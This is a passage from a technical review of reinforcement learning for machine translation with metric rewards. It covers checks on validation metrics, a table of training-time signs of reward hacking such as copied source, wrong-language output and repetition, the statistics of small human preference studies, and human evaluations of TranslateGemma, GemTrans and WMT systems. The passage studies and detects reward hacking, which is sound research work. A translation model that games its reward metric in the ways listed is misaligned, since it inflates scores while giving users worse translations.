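Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe COMET-22 as fully independent validation with no overlap with the reward. A note to their results, however, acknowledges that it shares architectural lineage with COMET-Kiwi. The overlap is large:

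- Everyone named on *COMET-22* also worked on COMET-Kiwi, and both metrics use the same software framework.
- Both learned from Direct Assessment scores.
- Unbabel built the downloadable COMET-22 on XLM-R, the model from which COMET-Kiwi's usual encoder descends. Both therefore lack pretraining in Tibetan and Yoruba.

COMET-22 uses a reference, but this only partly protects it from rewarding translations in the wrong language. In their study of COMET's pitfalls, Zouhar and colleagues found that one system's English-to-Russian translations scored 0.853. When they substituted the system's Ukrainian translations of the same texts, the score was still 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, higher than fluent but unrelated Russian sentences, which scored 0.463.

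The larger Yoruba model's scores don't suggest that training exploited COMET-Kiwi, although Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspected reward hacking because COMET-22 fell slightly while chrF++ rose. Exploiting COMET-Kiwi would more likely have raised COMET-22, a closely related metric, and lowered chrF++, much as COMET-22 rose and BLEURT fell in the experiment by He and colleagues.

BERTScore is more independent, since it compares word vectors with a reference and doesn't learn from human ratings. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between gains in BERTScore and gains in chrF++. That correlation depends heavily on Traditional Chinese, which has by far the largest gain on both metrics. The correlation for the other 12 languages, recalculated from their results, is about 0.50 and not statistically significant.

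For a model trained with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi as rewards, sensible validation scores are chrF++, MetricX with a reference, and scores from a language model whose instructions specify the target language. MetricX uses a different encoder from the two rewards, although, like COMET-Kiwi, it was trained on WMT ratings. All three need a few hundred reference translations to work well.

### What to monitor during training

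Most of the known failures leave a trace that a simple program can detect:

| Failure | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Copied source | chrF between output and source, and the share of exact copies | rises above the level of human translations |
| Wrong language | share of outputs in the target language, from an identifier that isn't part of the reward | falls, possibly late in training |
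| Added content | output length divided by source length | more unusually high values |
| Missing content | the same ratio | more unusually low values |
| Translation written twice | similarity between the two halves of an output | rises, with lengths near double |
| Same text for many sources | entropy of the outputs | falls below that of the references |
| Unknown weakness | reward and chrF++ on the same held-out sentences | reward rises while chrF++ falls |

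The human references and the model's outputs before reinforcement learning show how much copying and what output lengths are normal for each language. Some copying is legitimate because names and numbers can stay the same in translation, and a good translation of a short source can be twice as long as the source. Extreme lengths are more informative than the average, which can look normal when some outputs are too long and others too short.

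Logging the two parts of the hybrid reward separately also helps. LaBSE scores approaching 1 suggest that the model is copying the source, because even a good translation rarely has the same vector as the original text. If the rewards within each group become almost identical, variance collapse is the more likely problem.

These checks should run at every saved checkpoint, on the model's normal output as well as its training samples. When a check's result changes suddenly, the quickest way to diagnose the cause is to read the 20 outputs whose reward rose most while their chrF++ fell. Copies and repeated text are obvious even to someone who doesn't know the target language. But a fluent paraphrase can also lower chrF++, and only someone who reads both languages can tell it from an invented sentence.

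## Measuring whether people notice the gain

A higher chrF++ score matters to users only if they prefer the new translations to the old ones. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested this in four of their 13 languages, chosen to cover both large and small gains. For each language, they drew 50 test sentences at random, and one bilingual reader compared the smaller model's translations from before and after training. The two versions appeared unlabelled and in random order, and the reader could rate them as tied.

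The counts below follow from the published percentages. Bengali has only 45 pairs and Polish 46, because some judgements are missing.

| Target language | chrF++ gain | COMET-22 gain | Preferred trained | Preferred untrained | Ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | +0.092 | 34 (68%) | 4 (8%) | 12 (24%) | < 0.001 |
| Bengali | +1.98 | +0.004 | 9 (20%) | 14 (31%) | 22 (49%) | 0.895 |
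| Turkish | +0.91 | +0.001 | 21 (42%) | 21 (42%) | 8 (16%) | 0.561 |
| Polish | +0.41 | 0.000 | 16 (35%) | 19 (41%) | 11 (24%) | 0.750 |

The p-values come from a binomial test, which ignores ties. It gives the probability that a reader who chose by tossing a coin would pick the trained model at least this often. In Bengali, the trained model won 9 of 23 non-tied pairs:

p = [C(23, 9) + C(23, 10) + … + C(23, 23)] / 2²³ = 7,507,638 / 8,388,608 = 0.895

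Here C(23, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 23. The same calculation reproduces the published values for Turkish and Polish, and gives about 3 in 10 million for Traditional Chinese.

The test is one-sided, so it can detect only improvement. A model that lost all 23 pairs would get a p-value of 1, which looks no more alarming in a table than 0.895. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the untrained model would win at least 14 of 23 pairs 20% of the time, so the Bengali result isn't good evidence of harm either.

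### What so few pairs can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 42 non-tied pairs, as in Turkish, readers have to prefer the trained model's translation in at least 27 for p to fall below 0.05. If the true rate of preference in such pairs were 55%, this would happen only about 15% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the three languages whose results were not significant.

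| Target language | Non-tied pairs | Wins needed | Power if the true preference is 55% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 42 | 27 | 15% | 34% | 84% |
| Polish | 35 | 23 | 13% | 31% | 77% |
| Bengali | 23 | 16 | 12% | 24% | 62% |

Even if the true preference were 60% in all three languages, there would be a 35% chance that none of the tests found it.

Across the three languages, the trained models won 46 of 100 non-tied pairs, so the true average preference for them could plausibly be between about 36% and 56%. A strong average preference for the trained models is therefore unlikely, at least among these three readers, but a slight preference for them or a moderate preference against them remains possible.

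Garcia-Estrada and colleagues take the near-equal results in Turkish and Polish as a sign that training did not make the translations worse, but the data are too weak to support this. In Turkish, a 21–21 split is compatible with any true preference from 34% to 66%. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) gives the same warning about a claim that a Chinese-to-English system had matched human translators: a tie can mean that the test is too weak to find a difference. Small samples are also common in other fields. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that recent human evaluations of text summaries typically used 50 to 100 examples, which was enough for 80% power only when the systems differed by more than 5 points on ROUGE, a word-overlap metric.

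### The claimed threshold near 2 points

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that there is a clear "perceptibility threshold" and that people typically don't notice chrF++ gains below 2 points. They are more cautious in their appendix, where they say the study is too small for strong conclusions about small gains.

Only the gain for Traditional Chinese is above the proposed threshold. The results would fit a threshold of 2.5 or 3.5 points just as well, or no threshold. The researchers also believe that the untrained model mixes scripts. If it does, part of the Chinese gain may come from output in the right script, which any reader would notice at once.

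The Turkish result also doesn't fit the idea that small gains are imperceptible. The Turkish reader had a preference in 84% of pairs, compared with 76% for the Chinese reader, although the chrF++ gain for Turkish was less than a quarter of the gain for Chinese. Unless many of those choices were guesses, the Turkish reader often saw a difference but preferred each model equally often.

A chrF++ point also probably doesn't mean the same thing in each language. The gain was 28% of the starting score in Chinese and 4% in Bengali. The difference is much larger on COMET-22, where the gain was 23 times as large in Chinese as in Bengali. The Chinese translations probably improved far more than the others.

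The paper cites *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, 2015) for the threshold. That work appeared in mid-2015, so it can't contain a threshold for chrF++, which Popović introduced in *chrF++* in September 2017. A threshold for another metric wouldn't carry over directly, because a one-point difference means different things on different metrics.

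The appendix suggests that the Bengali reader saw no improvement because COMET-type metrics are sensitive to surface fluency. That could explain a rise in the reward, but not the rise in chrF++, which compares the output with a human translation. The reader's result, 14 wins against 9, may also be due to chance.

### Metric differences that people usually agree with

Much larger studies have asked how big a metric difference has to be before people agree with it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, used human ratings that Microsoft had collected for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages. For each size of metric difference, they took the 300 pairs of systems with the closest differences. They then counted how often the human ratings favoured the same system as the metric, and fitted a smooth curve to the results:

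agreement = c / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here x is the metric difference, k sets how fast agreement rises, and c is the highest agreement the metric can reach. These are some of the differences needed, with COMET-type scores multiplied by 100:

| Agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | xCOMET, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
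| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.99 |
| 95% | never | never | 1.53 | 1.18 | 2.74 |

Agreement rises gradually, with no jump at 2 points. If chrF++ behaved like plain chrF, the gains in the preference study would correspond to about 57% agreement for Polish, 68% for Turkish and 84% for Bengali.

The 84% means that in 84% of comparisons between two systems with such a gap, the system with the higher chrF score also had the higher average human rating. It doesn't mean that 84% of readers, or readers of 84% of the sentences, would prefer the trained model. The difference in ratings may have been very small, so a reader who preferred the untrained Bengali model in 14 of 23 pairs doesn't contradict the table.

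Several things can shift these thresholds:

- **How closely the systems are related.** A gain of 2 BLEU points had about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. A model before and after training is a related pair, so the table may be too pessimistic about string metrics here.
- **The language.** For pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean, COMET-Kiwi's agreement with people followed roughly the same curve as elsewhere, but chrF's did not. That makes the chrF column a poor guide to the Traditional Chinese gain.
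- **The age of the data.** Over all differences, chrF agreed with people on 76.0% of pairs from 2019 to 2021 but only 61.4% from 2022 and 2023. COMET-Kiwi fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. Newer systems may be closer in quality, and the test texts had also become more varied.

The Python package *MT Metrics Thresholds* converts a difference on one metric into the estimated agreement and into the equivalent difference on another metric. Its PyPI page gives two chrF equivalents for a gain of 1 BLEU point, 0.710 and 0.665, but only 0.710 fits the published table.

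The threshold for accepting a new system also affects which mistakes are made. A low threshold accepts gains that human raters don't confirm, and a high one rejects gains that they would. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) proposed counting these two kinds of mistake separately.

Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, set a stricter standard using WMT24 data. They asked how large a metric difference must be for an 80% chance that experts' MQM scores also differ significantly. COMET-type scores are again multiplied by 100.

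| Metric | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| COMET-Kiwi, 2022 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The COMET-22 values are about three times the difference Kocmi and colleagues give for 80% agreement, because the human difference now has to be significant, not just in the same direction. The Traditional Chinese gains in chrF++ and COMET-22 exceed every value in their rows, while the gains in the other three languages are below every value.

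Freitag and colleagues write that their results for trained metrics align closely with those of Kocmi and colleagues. However, the figures they compare, such as 0.43 to 0.55 for COMET-22, come from a different test, which determines when a difference in metric scores is statistically significant and uses no human ratings.

Their thresholds are also uncertain, since each comes from fewer than 20 sets of translations. When they left out one system at a time and predicted its comparisons from the rest, as few as 17% of the predictions for COMET-Kiwi in English to German were correct. The thresholds for BLEU range from 1.4 to 11 points, which is another reason not to apply one language pair's threshold to another.

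### When the metric was also the reward

These thresholds describe systems that developers improved mostly in other ways, such as by adding data or using a larger model. When one such system scores higher than another on COMET-Kiwi, it is usually because its translations are better. The metric's errors favour one system about as often as the other.

Training against the metric weakens the link between score gains and human judgements. Suppose it raises COMET-Kiwi by 1.0 point. For systems not trained against the metric, a gain of that size would correspond to more than 90% agreement with people. But if 0.7 points came from exploiting the metric's errors, only 0.3 would reflect better translations, which corresponds to about 68% agreement. The score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from each source.

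When Pombal and colleagues used COMET-22 to select translations, the COMET-22 score rose by almost 2 points. A rise that large would normally mean that people prefer the selected translations 95% of the time, but the researchers reject that reading because the selection had distorted the scores. Kocmi and colleagues also advise against evaluating a system with a metric used to build it.

For a model trained with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi as rewards, the chrF thresholds are safer to use because chrF isn't part of the reward. But they still come from other kinds of systems, so only human evaluation can show whether the usual relation between chrF gains and human judgements holds for this model.

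### How many pairs a study needs

The required number of non-tied pairs depends on the smallest preference p that the study should detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is approximately

n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a true preference of 60%, this gives (1.235 / 0.10)², or about 150 pairs. For 55%, the denominator is half as large, so about four times as many pairs are needed.

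| True preference | Non-tied pairs | All pairs, if 16% are ties (as in Turkish) | All pairs, if 49% are ties (as in Bengali) | Non-tied pairs, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 620 | 730 | 1,200 | 780 |
| 60% | 150 | 180 | 300 | 190 |
| 65% | 67 | 79 | 130 | 85 |
| 70% | 37 | 44 | 72 | 47 |

Fifty pairs are enough to confirm a large improvement but not a modest one. To detect a 55% preference in Bengali, a study would need more than the 1,012 sentences in the FLORES-200 test set.

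A two-sided test needs about a quarter more pairs than a one-sided test, but it is the better choice here because training on a metric can also make translations worse. Showing that training hasn't made them worse takes a large study too. If the two models are equally good, it takes about 610 non-tied pairs to show that people prefer the trained model in at least 45% of them.

Studies that collect absolute scores have the same problem. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons of systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 ratings per system. The English-to-French comparisons could reliably detect differences of 3.8 points or more out of 100, but the typical difference was 1.2. In nine of the ten language directions with the most comparisons, the typical difference was too small to detect reliably. *The statistical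 advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates that detecting a difference of 1 point at WMT takes at least 10,000 ratings.

Wei and colleagues recommend interim testing to reduce the number of ratings a study needs. The developer decides in advance how many times to test the data, uses a stricter significance level each time, and stops early if the result is clear. In their data, this saved 18% of the ratings without reducing power. Adding pairs until the result becomes significant isn't valid, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive.

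### Ties

Leaving out ties makes the test simple, but the preference share alone can then mislead. A 60% preference among non-tied pairs could mean that readers favour the trained model in 54% of all pairs and the untrained one in 36%. If 90% of pairs are ties, it means 6% against 4%, which few users would ever notice. A study should therefore also report the net preference:

net preference = (wins − losses) / all pairs

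It is +60% for Traditional Chinese, 0 for Turkish, −7% for Polish and −11% for Bengali.

Some ties may arise because both models produce identical translations, which is quite possible when training changes only a small adapter. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues don't report how many pairs were identical. A program can find these pairs beforehand and count them as ties, leaving the readers more time for the rest.

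### Several raters

With one reader per language, a personal preference for formal wording, say, could decide the result. More raters reduce this risk, but having them judge the same sentences adds less information than the number of judgements suggests. If m raters judge each of n sentences and their judgements correlate at ρ, the study is worth roughly this many independent judgements:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

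Three raters who judge the same 50 sentences give 150 judgements. If their judgements of the same sentence have a correlation of 0.4, the 150 are as informative as about 83 independent judgements. Giving each rater different sentences is more efficient, but then nobody can measure how well the raters agree.

A compromise is to have each of three raters judge 60 sentences that the others don't see, plus 40 that all three judge. That covers 220 sentences with 300 judgements. If 30% of the sentences are ties, about 150 remain, which is enough to detect a 60% preference.

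Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the shared sentences between two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose the trained model 40% of the time, the untrained one 40% and a tie 20%, they will agree on 36% of pairs by chance (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04). An observed agreement of 60% then gives a kappa of 0.24 / 0.64, or 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

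A second Turkish reader would have been especially useful. If both readers had mostly chosen the same translations, the developer could have concluded that training improved about as many sentences as it damaged, and then looked for what the damaged ones had in common. If their choices had matched no better than chance, that would have meant most of the 42 preferences were probably guesses or matters of taste.

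### Preferences or marked errors

A preference test counts every win equally, whether the difference is a comma or a reversed meaning. Suppose the trained model wins 60 of 100 pairs by avoiding one minor error in each, and loses the other 40 by making one major error in each. It wins the preference test, but with MQM weights of 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, it gains 60 points and loses 200, so its average score falls by 1.4 points per sentence.

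Error marking reveals this and also shows what kind of mistake training has introduced. But absolute scores vary a lot. In two sets of professional ratings that Wei and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation was about 26 points out of 100. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power in a one-sided test takes about 2,100 ratings per system if raters score different sentences for each system. About 1,050 sentences are enough if the same raters score both systems' translations of the same sentences and the two scores correlate at 0.5. *Experts, Errors, and Context* also recommends using the same sentences, and where possible the same raters, for all systems in an MQM study.

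A developer with a limited budget can collect preferences for all pairs and have a professional mark errors only where a reader preferred the untrained model. In the four-language study, that would have meant 58 pairs, 14 of them in Bengali. The marked errors can't give a fair average score, because the sample contains only pairs the trained model lost, but they would show whether it lost because of awkward wording or changes in meaning.

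## Human evaluations of systems trained on metric rewards

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues describe trying reinforcement learning on Google's first neural translation system. Their reward was GLEU, a string metric adapted from BLEU to suit single sentences better. For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a group of combined models from 40.35 to 41.16. But when people rated 500 sentences from 0 to 6, the average was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after it. Human translations averaged 4.82.

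Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not measure what readers value. The small gain alone could be enough. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* reports that people agree with a BLEU difference of about 0.8 only 60% of the time.

Later studies mostly used learned metrics as rewards, and people have judged the results more favourably:

- Liu and colleagues had annotators compare translations by LLaMAX with and without WALAR, their reward that adds a language check and word alignment to MetricX.
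- Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, rewarded individual words instead of whole translations.
- Uhlig and colleagues (2025), in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, introduced Direct Quality Optimization, which uses a quality estimation model in place of human preferences.
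- Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, describe Google's open translation models, which learned from five rewards at once.

| Study | Reward | Languages | Metric gain | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | GLEU | English to French | BLEU +0.81 | ratings of 500 sentences: 4.46 → 4.44 out of 6 |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi | English to four languages | chrF++ +0.41 to +3.94 | one reader per language: better in Traditional Chinese, no clear change in the others |
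| WALAR | MetricX with two checks | Azerbaijani–Portuguese | spBLEU +2.2 on average over 1,414 directions | preferred in 42% of cases, tied in 34% |
| WALAR | the same | English–Kannada | the same | preferred in 51%, tied in 39% |
| Ramos and colleagues | xCOMET's error marks | several pairs | higher scores than the baselines | agreed with the metrics |
| Direct Quality Optimization | quality estimation model | many, through one model | higher scores in all languages | confirmed the improvement |
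| TranslateGemma, 27B | MetricX, AutoMQM, chrF and two others | ten pairs | MetricX error 4.04 → 3.09 | professional MQM: better in seven pairs, about equal in two, worse in one |

### Which comparisons isolate the reward

The 2016 study, the four-language study and WALAR each compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so the training must have caused any real difference. But these comparisons don't show how much each part of a combined reward contributed. For example, nobody asked people to compare a model trained with LaBSE alone to one trained with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi.

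Annotators preferred the untrained model to WALAR in 24% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and 10% of English–Kannada cases. The net preference for WALAR was 18 and 41 percentage points, respectively. The Kannada result would be statistically significant with about 20 pairs, and the Azerbaijani–Portuguese result with about 100. Annotators judged only the full version of WALAR, so their preferences don't show whether MetricX, the language check or the word alignment was responsible for the improvement.

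Ramos and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the reward's form, because they compared sentence-level and token-level training. With a sentence-level reward, one wrong word lowers the reward for every word in the translation, even the correct ones. xCOMET marks the faulty words and how severe each error is, so token-level training can penalise just those words. The researchers found that token-level training improved translation quality and was more stable.

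Direct Quality Optimization trains a translation model on pairs of its outputs, making the one that a quality estimation model scores higher more likely and the other less likely. Uhlig and colleagues trained on only some of the model's languages, but translations improved in the others too. This is a good sign, because the model can't directly exploit the metric's errors in languages where the metric never scored its output. A weakness that the metric has across languages, such as a preference for a certain style, could still carry over.

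### TranslateGemma

Finkelstein and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a general language model, in two stages. The first was supervised training on human translations and on synthetic ones by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each source text, Gemini produced 128 translations and MetricX selected the best. The second stage was reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- **MetricX-24**, used without a reference.
- **AutoMQM**, a version of Gemma 3 trained to mark errors as MQM raters do.
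- **chrF**, which compared each translation with the synthetic one.
- **A naturalness judge**, a language model that marked passages a native speaker would not have written.
- **A general reward model** for other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions.

Training applied the MetricX and chrF scores to every word of a translation, but marks from AutoMQM and the naturalness judge only to the marked words. It then added up the resulting advantages.

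Professional translators then judged the output in ten language pairs. The same person rated all systems' translations of a given document. The table shows the seven pairs with English as the source. Lower scores are better for both MetricX and MQM.

| Target language | MetricX: Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | MQM: Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
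| Italian | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| German | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Marathi | 4.11 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Korean | 3.43 | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.36 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Chinese | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.07 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Serbian | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.68 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |

The human ratings support most of the 27B model's gains. But in English to German, the MetricX error fell by 27% while the translators saw no improvement. Czech to German also barely changed, from 10.2 to 10.3. Czech to Ukrainian improved from 6.3 to 5.3, but Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the Japanese result was due to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. They give no reason for the German results.

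Metric scores and human ratings disagree more clearly for the 12B model. Its average MetricX error is 3.60, compared with 4.04 for Gemma 3 27B, and its COMET-22 score is slightly better. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that it surpasses the larger model. But the translators rated it better than the 27B model in only two of the ten language pairs, Italian and Marathi. They rated the two models equally in Swahili and the 12B model worse in the other seven. In Serbian, it had the best MetricX score of the three models and by far the worst human score.

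The metric scores come from WMT24++ and the translators' scores from WMT25, so the difference in texts may explain part of the disagreement. The WMT25 texts were deliberately difficult, and a larger model may translate them better than a smaller one. But MetricX was also used to select the training data and as a reward, so its scores probably overstate the improvement.

These results can't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the translators compared the finished models with the original Gemma 3 and nobody judged a version that had been through only the supervised stage. Even a comparison with that version would not isolate the effect of training with metrics, since both stages used MetricX.

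### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published before the human evaluation, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems by automatic metrics. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and that optimising for the ranking's metrics could inflate a system's scores. To reduce this bias, they included GEMBA-ESA, which has a language model judge each translation, but some participants had already used it as a reward.

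The final results can be used to check the warning. The table shows each system's average rank among the machine systems that people judged, recalculated from the official scores. It excludes Egyptian Arabic, because many systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic, and Bhojpuri and Maasai, because their automatic ranking used only chrF++.

| System | Training or selection | Language pairs | Average automatic place | Average human place |
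|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO with xCOMET and GEMBA | 13 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | preference training, selects among candidates | 13 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| GemTrans | reinforcement learning with metrics | 13 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Laniqo | preference training, selects among candidates | 11 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Wenyiil | preference training, selects among candidates | 10 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Algharb | preference training, selects among candidates | 10 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
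| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no known use of metrics | 13 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | no known use of metrics | 13 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Claude 4 | no known use of metrics | 13 | 10.3 | 6.2 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, CommandA-WMT and Laniqo ranked clearly lower in human evaluation than on automatic metrics, while Claude 4 ranked much higher. This is consistent with the warning, but Wenyiil and Algharb also select among candidates and did better in human evaluation. Which metric a system uses, and how, may matter more than whether it uses one.

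Kocmi and colleagues write that Shy-hunyuan-MT performed considerably worse than the top systems in the human evaluation, which is true for some languages but misleading as a general description. In the 11 of these language pairs scored from 0 to 100, the median gap between it and the best machine system was only 2.0 points. Its average rank in the human evaluation was slightly better than GPT-4.1's, although it has just 7 billion parameters. The metrics had also ranked it first in every language pair, so its rank could not improve in the human evaluation. The results suggest that the metrics exaggerated its lead over other good systems, not that training on metrics produced bad translations. Nobody judged the model without GRPO, so its high quality may also come from other parts of its training.

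For translation into Egyptian Arabic, the middle-sized COMET-Kiwi tended to give higher scores to systems that people scored lower, with a correlation of −0.87 across the 18 machine systems. People gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2, for example, while COMET-Kiwi gave them 0.534 and 0.658. The metric doesn't account for which variety of Arabic the task requires, and it gave higher scores to systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic. Using it as a reward for Egyptian Arabic would probably train a model to stop writing Egyptian.

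In Bhojpuri, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT near the bottom of the systems that people judged, and people ranked it last, with a score of 1.7. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked it first, but people gave it only 4.8. No system scored above 9.8 in Maasai, so the ranking there provides little evidence about useful translation.

### Literal and creative translation in GemTrans

GemTrans was Google's research submission to WMT25. Like TranslateGemma, it started from Gemma 3 and had supervised training, then reinforcement learning with metrics as rewards. Its developers found that changing the mix of rewards made the model more literal or more creative. They chose the creative version as their main entry because they expected people to prefer natural-sounding text, accepting that it might be less accurate.

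In a detailed analysis of English-to-Serbian translations, a translation researcher marked errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages in 40 documents. The idiomatic passages made up 5.67% of the words in GemTrans's output, compared with about 4.2% in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. But 9.6% of GemTrans's words were in passages marked as errors, many of them wrong endings or failures of agreement. The analysis relied on one annotator and covered one target language, so it can't establish how the rewards affected the system in general.

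People judged the original Gemma 3 27B in five of the language pairs in which they judged GemTrans. AutoRank is the organisers' combined automatic score, where 1 is best. The human scores run from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | AutoRank: Gemma 3 | GemTrans | Human score: Gemma 3 | GemTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.0 | 4.4 | 88.6 | 90.2 |
| Czech to German | 7.2 | 6.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
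| English to Czech | 9.2 | 5.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
| English to Estonian | 7.6 | 5.1 | 45.9 | 51.7 |
| English to Russian | 8.9 | 5.1 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

GemTrans beat Gemma 3 on AutoRank in all five language pairs. People scored it higher in four, but Estonian is the only pair with a large gain and the only one where the two systems' official rank ranges do not overlap. For Russian, an AutoRank improvement of 3.8 corresponds to less than one point in the human score. As with TranslateGemma, the comparison covers the whole training process. GemTrans also edited its translations after producing them, which is another difference between the two systems.

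### Metrics that treat systems unequally

A metric can match human scores on most systems and still score one of them wrongly. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2025) therefore argue in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* that correlation with human scores is not enough. They argue that a metric should also treat systems equally, so that a given score corresponds to the same human-judged quality whichever system produced the translation.

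One way to check this is to fit a single relation between metric and human scores over all systems, and then calculate for each system:

deviation = actual human score − human score predicted from the metric

A negative deviation means that the metric overrates the system. The WMT25 results for English to Czech allow a simple version of this check. A straight line fitted to the 19 machine systems gives

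predicted human score = 76.5 − 5.43 × (MetricX error − 6.86)

Here are the deviations for seven of the systems:

| System | MetricX error | Predicted human score | Actual human score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 7.9 | 70.8 | 79.6 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.2 | 80.1 | 88.7 | +8.6 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 5.5 | 83.9 | 87.1 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 | 73.0 | 75.6 | +2.6 |
| GemTrans | 5.8 | 82.2 | 73.2 | −9.0 |
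| Laniqo | 6.5 | 78.4 | 66.1 | −12.3 |
| SalamandraTA | 7.3 | 74.1 | 60.3 | −13.8 |

Training reduced the MetricX error from 7.5 for Gemma 3 to 5.8 for GemTrans. If MetricX scores corresponded to human scores in the same way for both systems, people should have scored GemTrans about nine points higher than Gemma 3, but they scored it 2.4 points lower. A correlation test could easily miss this, because one inaccurately scored system has little effect on a correlation across 19 systems.

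The four systems that MetricX overrated most all trained on metrics or used them to choose translations. This doesn't prove that the metrics caused the overrating. Systems with low human scores tend to fall below a line fitted to the same data, and these four were among the weaker systems. TowerPlus-9B, which used neither technique in this evaluation, was also overrated, with a deviation of −5.0, compared with −6.6 for SRPOL, the fourth most overrated system. The comparison between GemTrans and Gemma 3 is more informative because they share a base model.

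Differences in how much a metric overrates systems matter most when a developer compares a model with its earlier version, because training can change that amount.

### TranslateGemma's output at WMT26

The published human ratings from WMT26 cover 48 systems. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues analysed the ratings for 16 language pairs (*In the Blind*, 2026). They had entered a system called PseudoRef, which chose one translation per document from candidates generated by seven families of models. It chose mainly by MetricX score, with a penalty for candidates in the wrong language.

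The table compares each family's average MetricX error over all its candidates with the human scores of the candidates that PseudoRef selected.

| Model family | MetricX error | Human score of selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
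| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

TranslateGemma had the best MetricX score, but human raters scored its selected translations about 25 points lower than those of the two commercial models. Across the seven families, the rank correlation between MetricX and the human scores was only 0.07.

The selected translations come from different documents, so their human scores are not directly comparable. Kanojia and colleagues therefore compared PseudoRef with Gemini 3.1 Pro's entry on the same segments. PseudoRef scored 1.4 points lower than Gemini where it had chosen a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and 17.3 points lower where it had chosen one by the five open families. Gemini's score was nearly the same in both groups (82.8 and 82.5), so harder texts can't explain the gap.

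Training on MetricX is a plausible reason why MetricX overrates TranslateGemma, but the evaluation doesn't isolate it. There are at least three other possible causes:

- **Selection.** MetricX picked the translations it liked best, which favours candidates it overrates, whatever their training.
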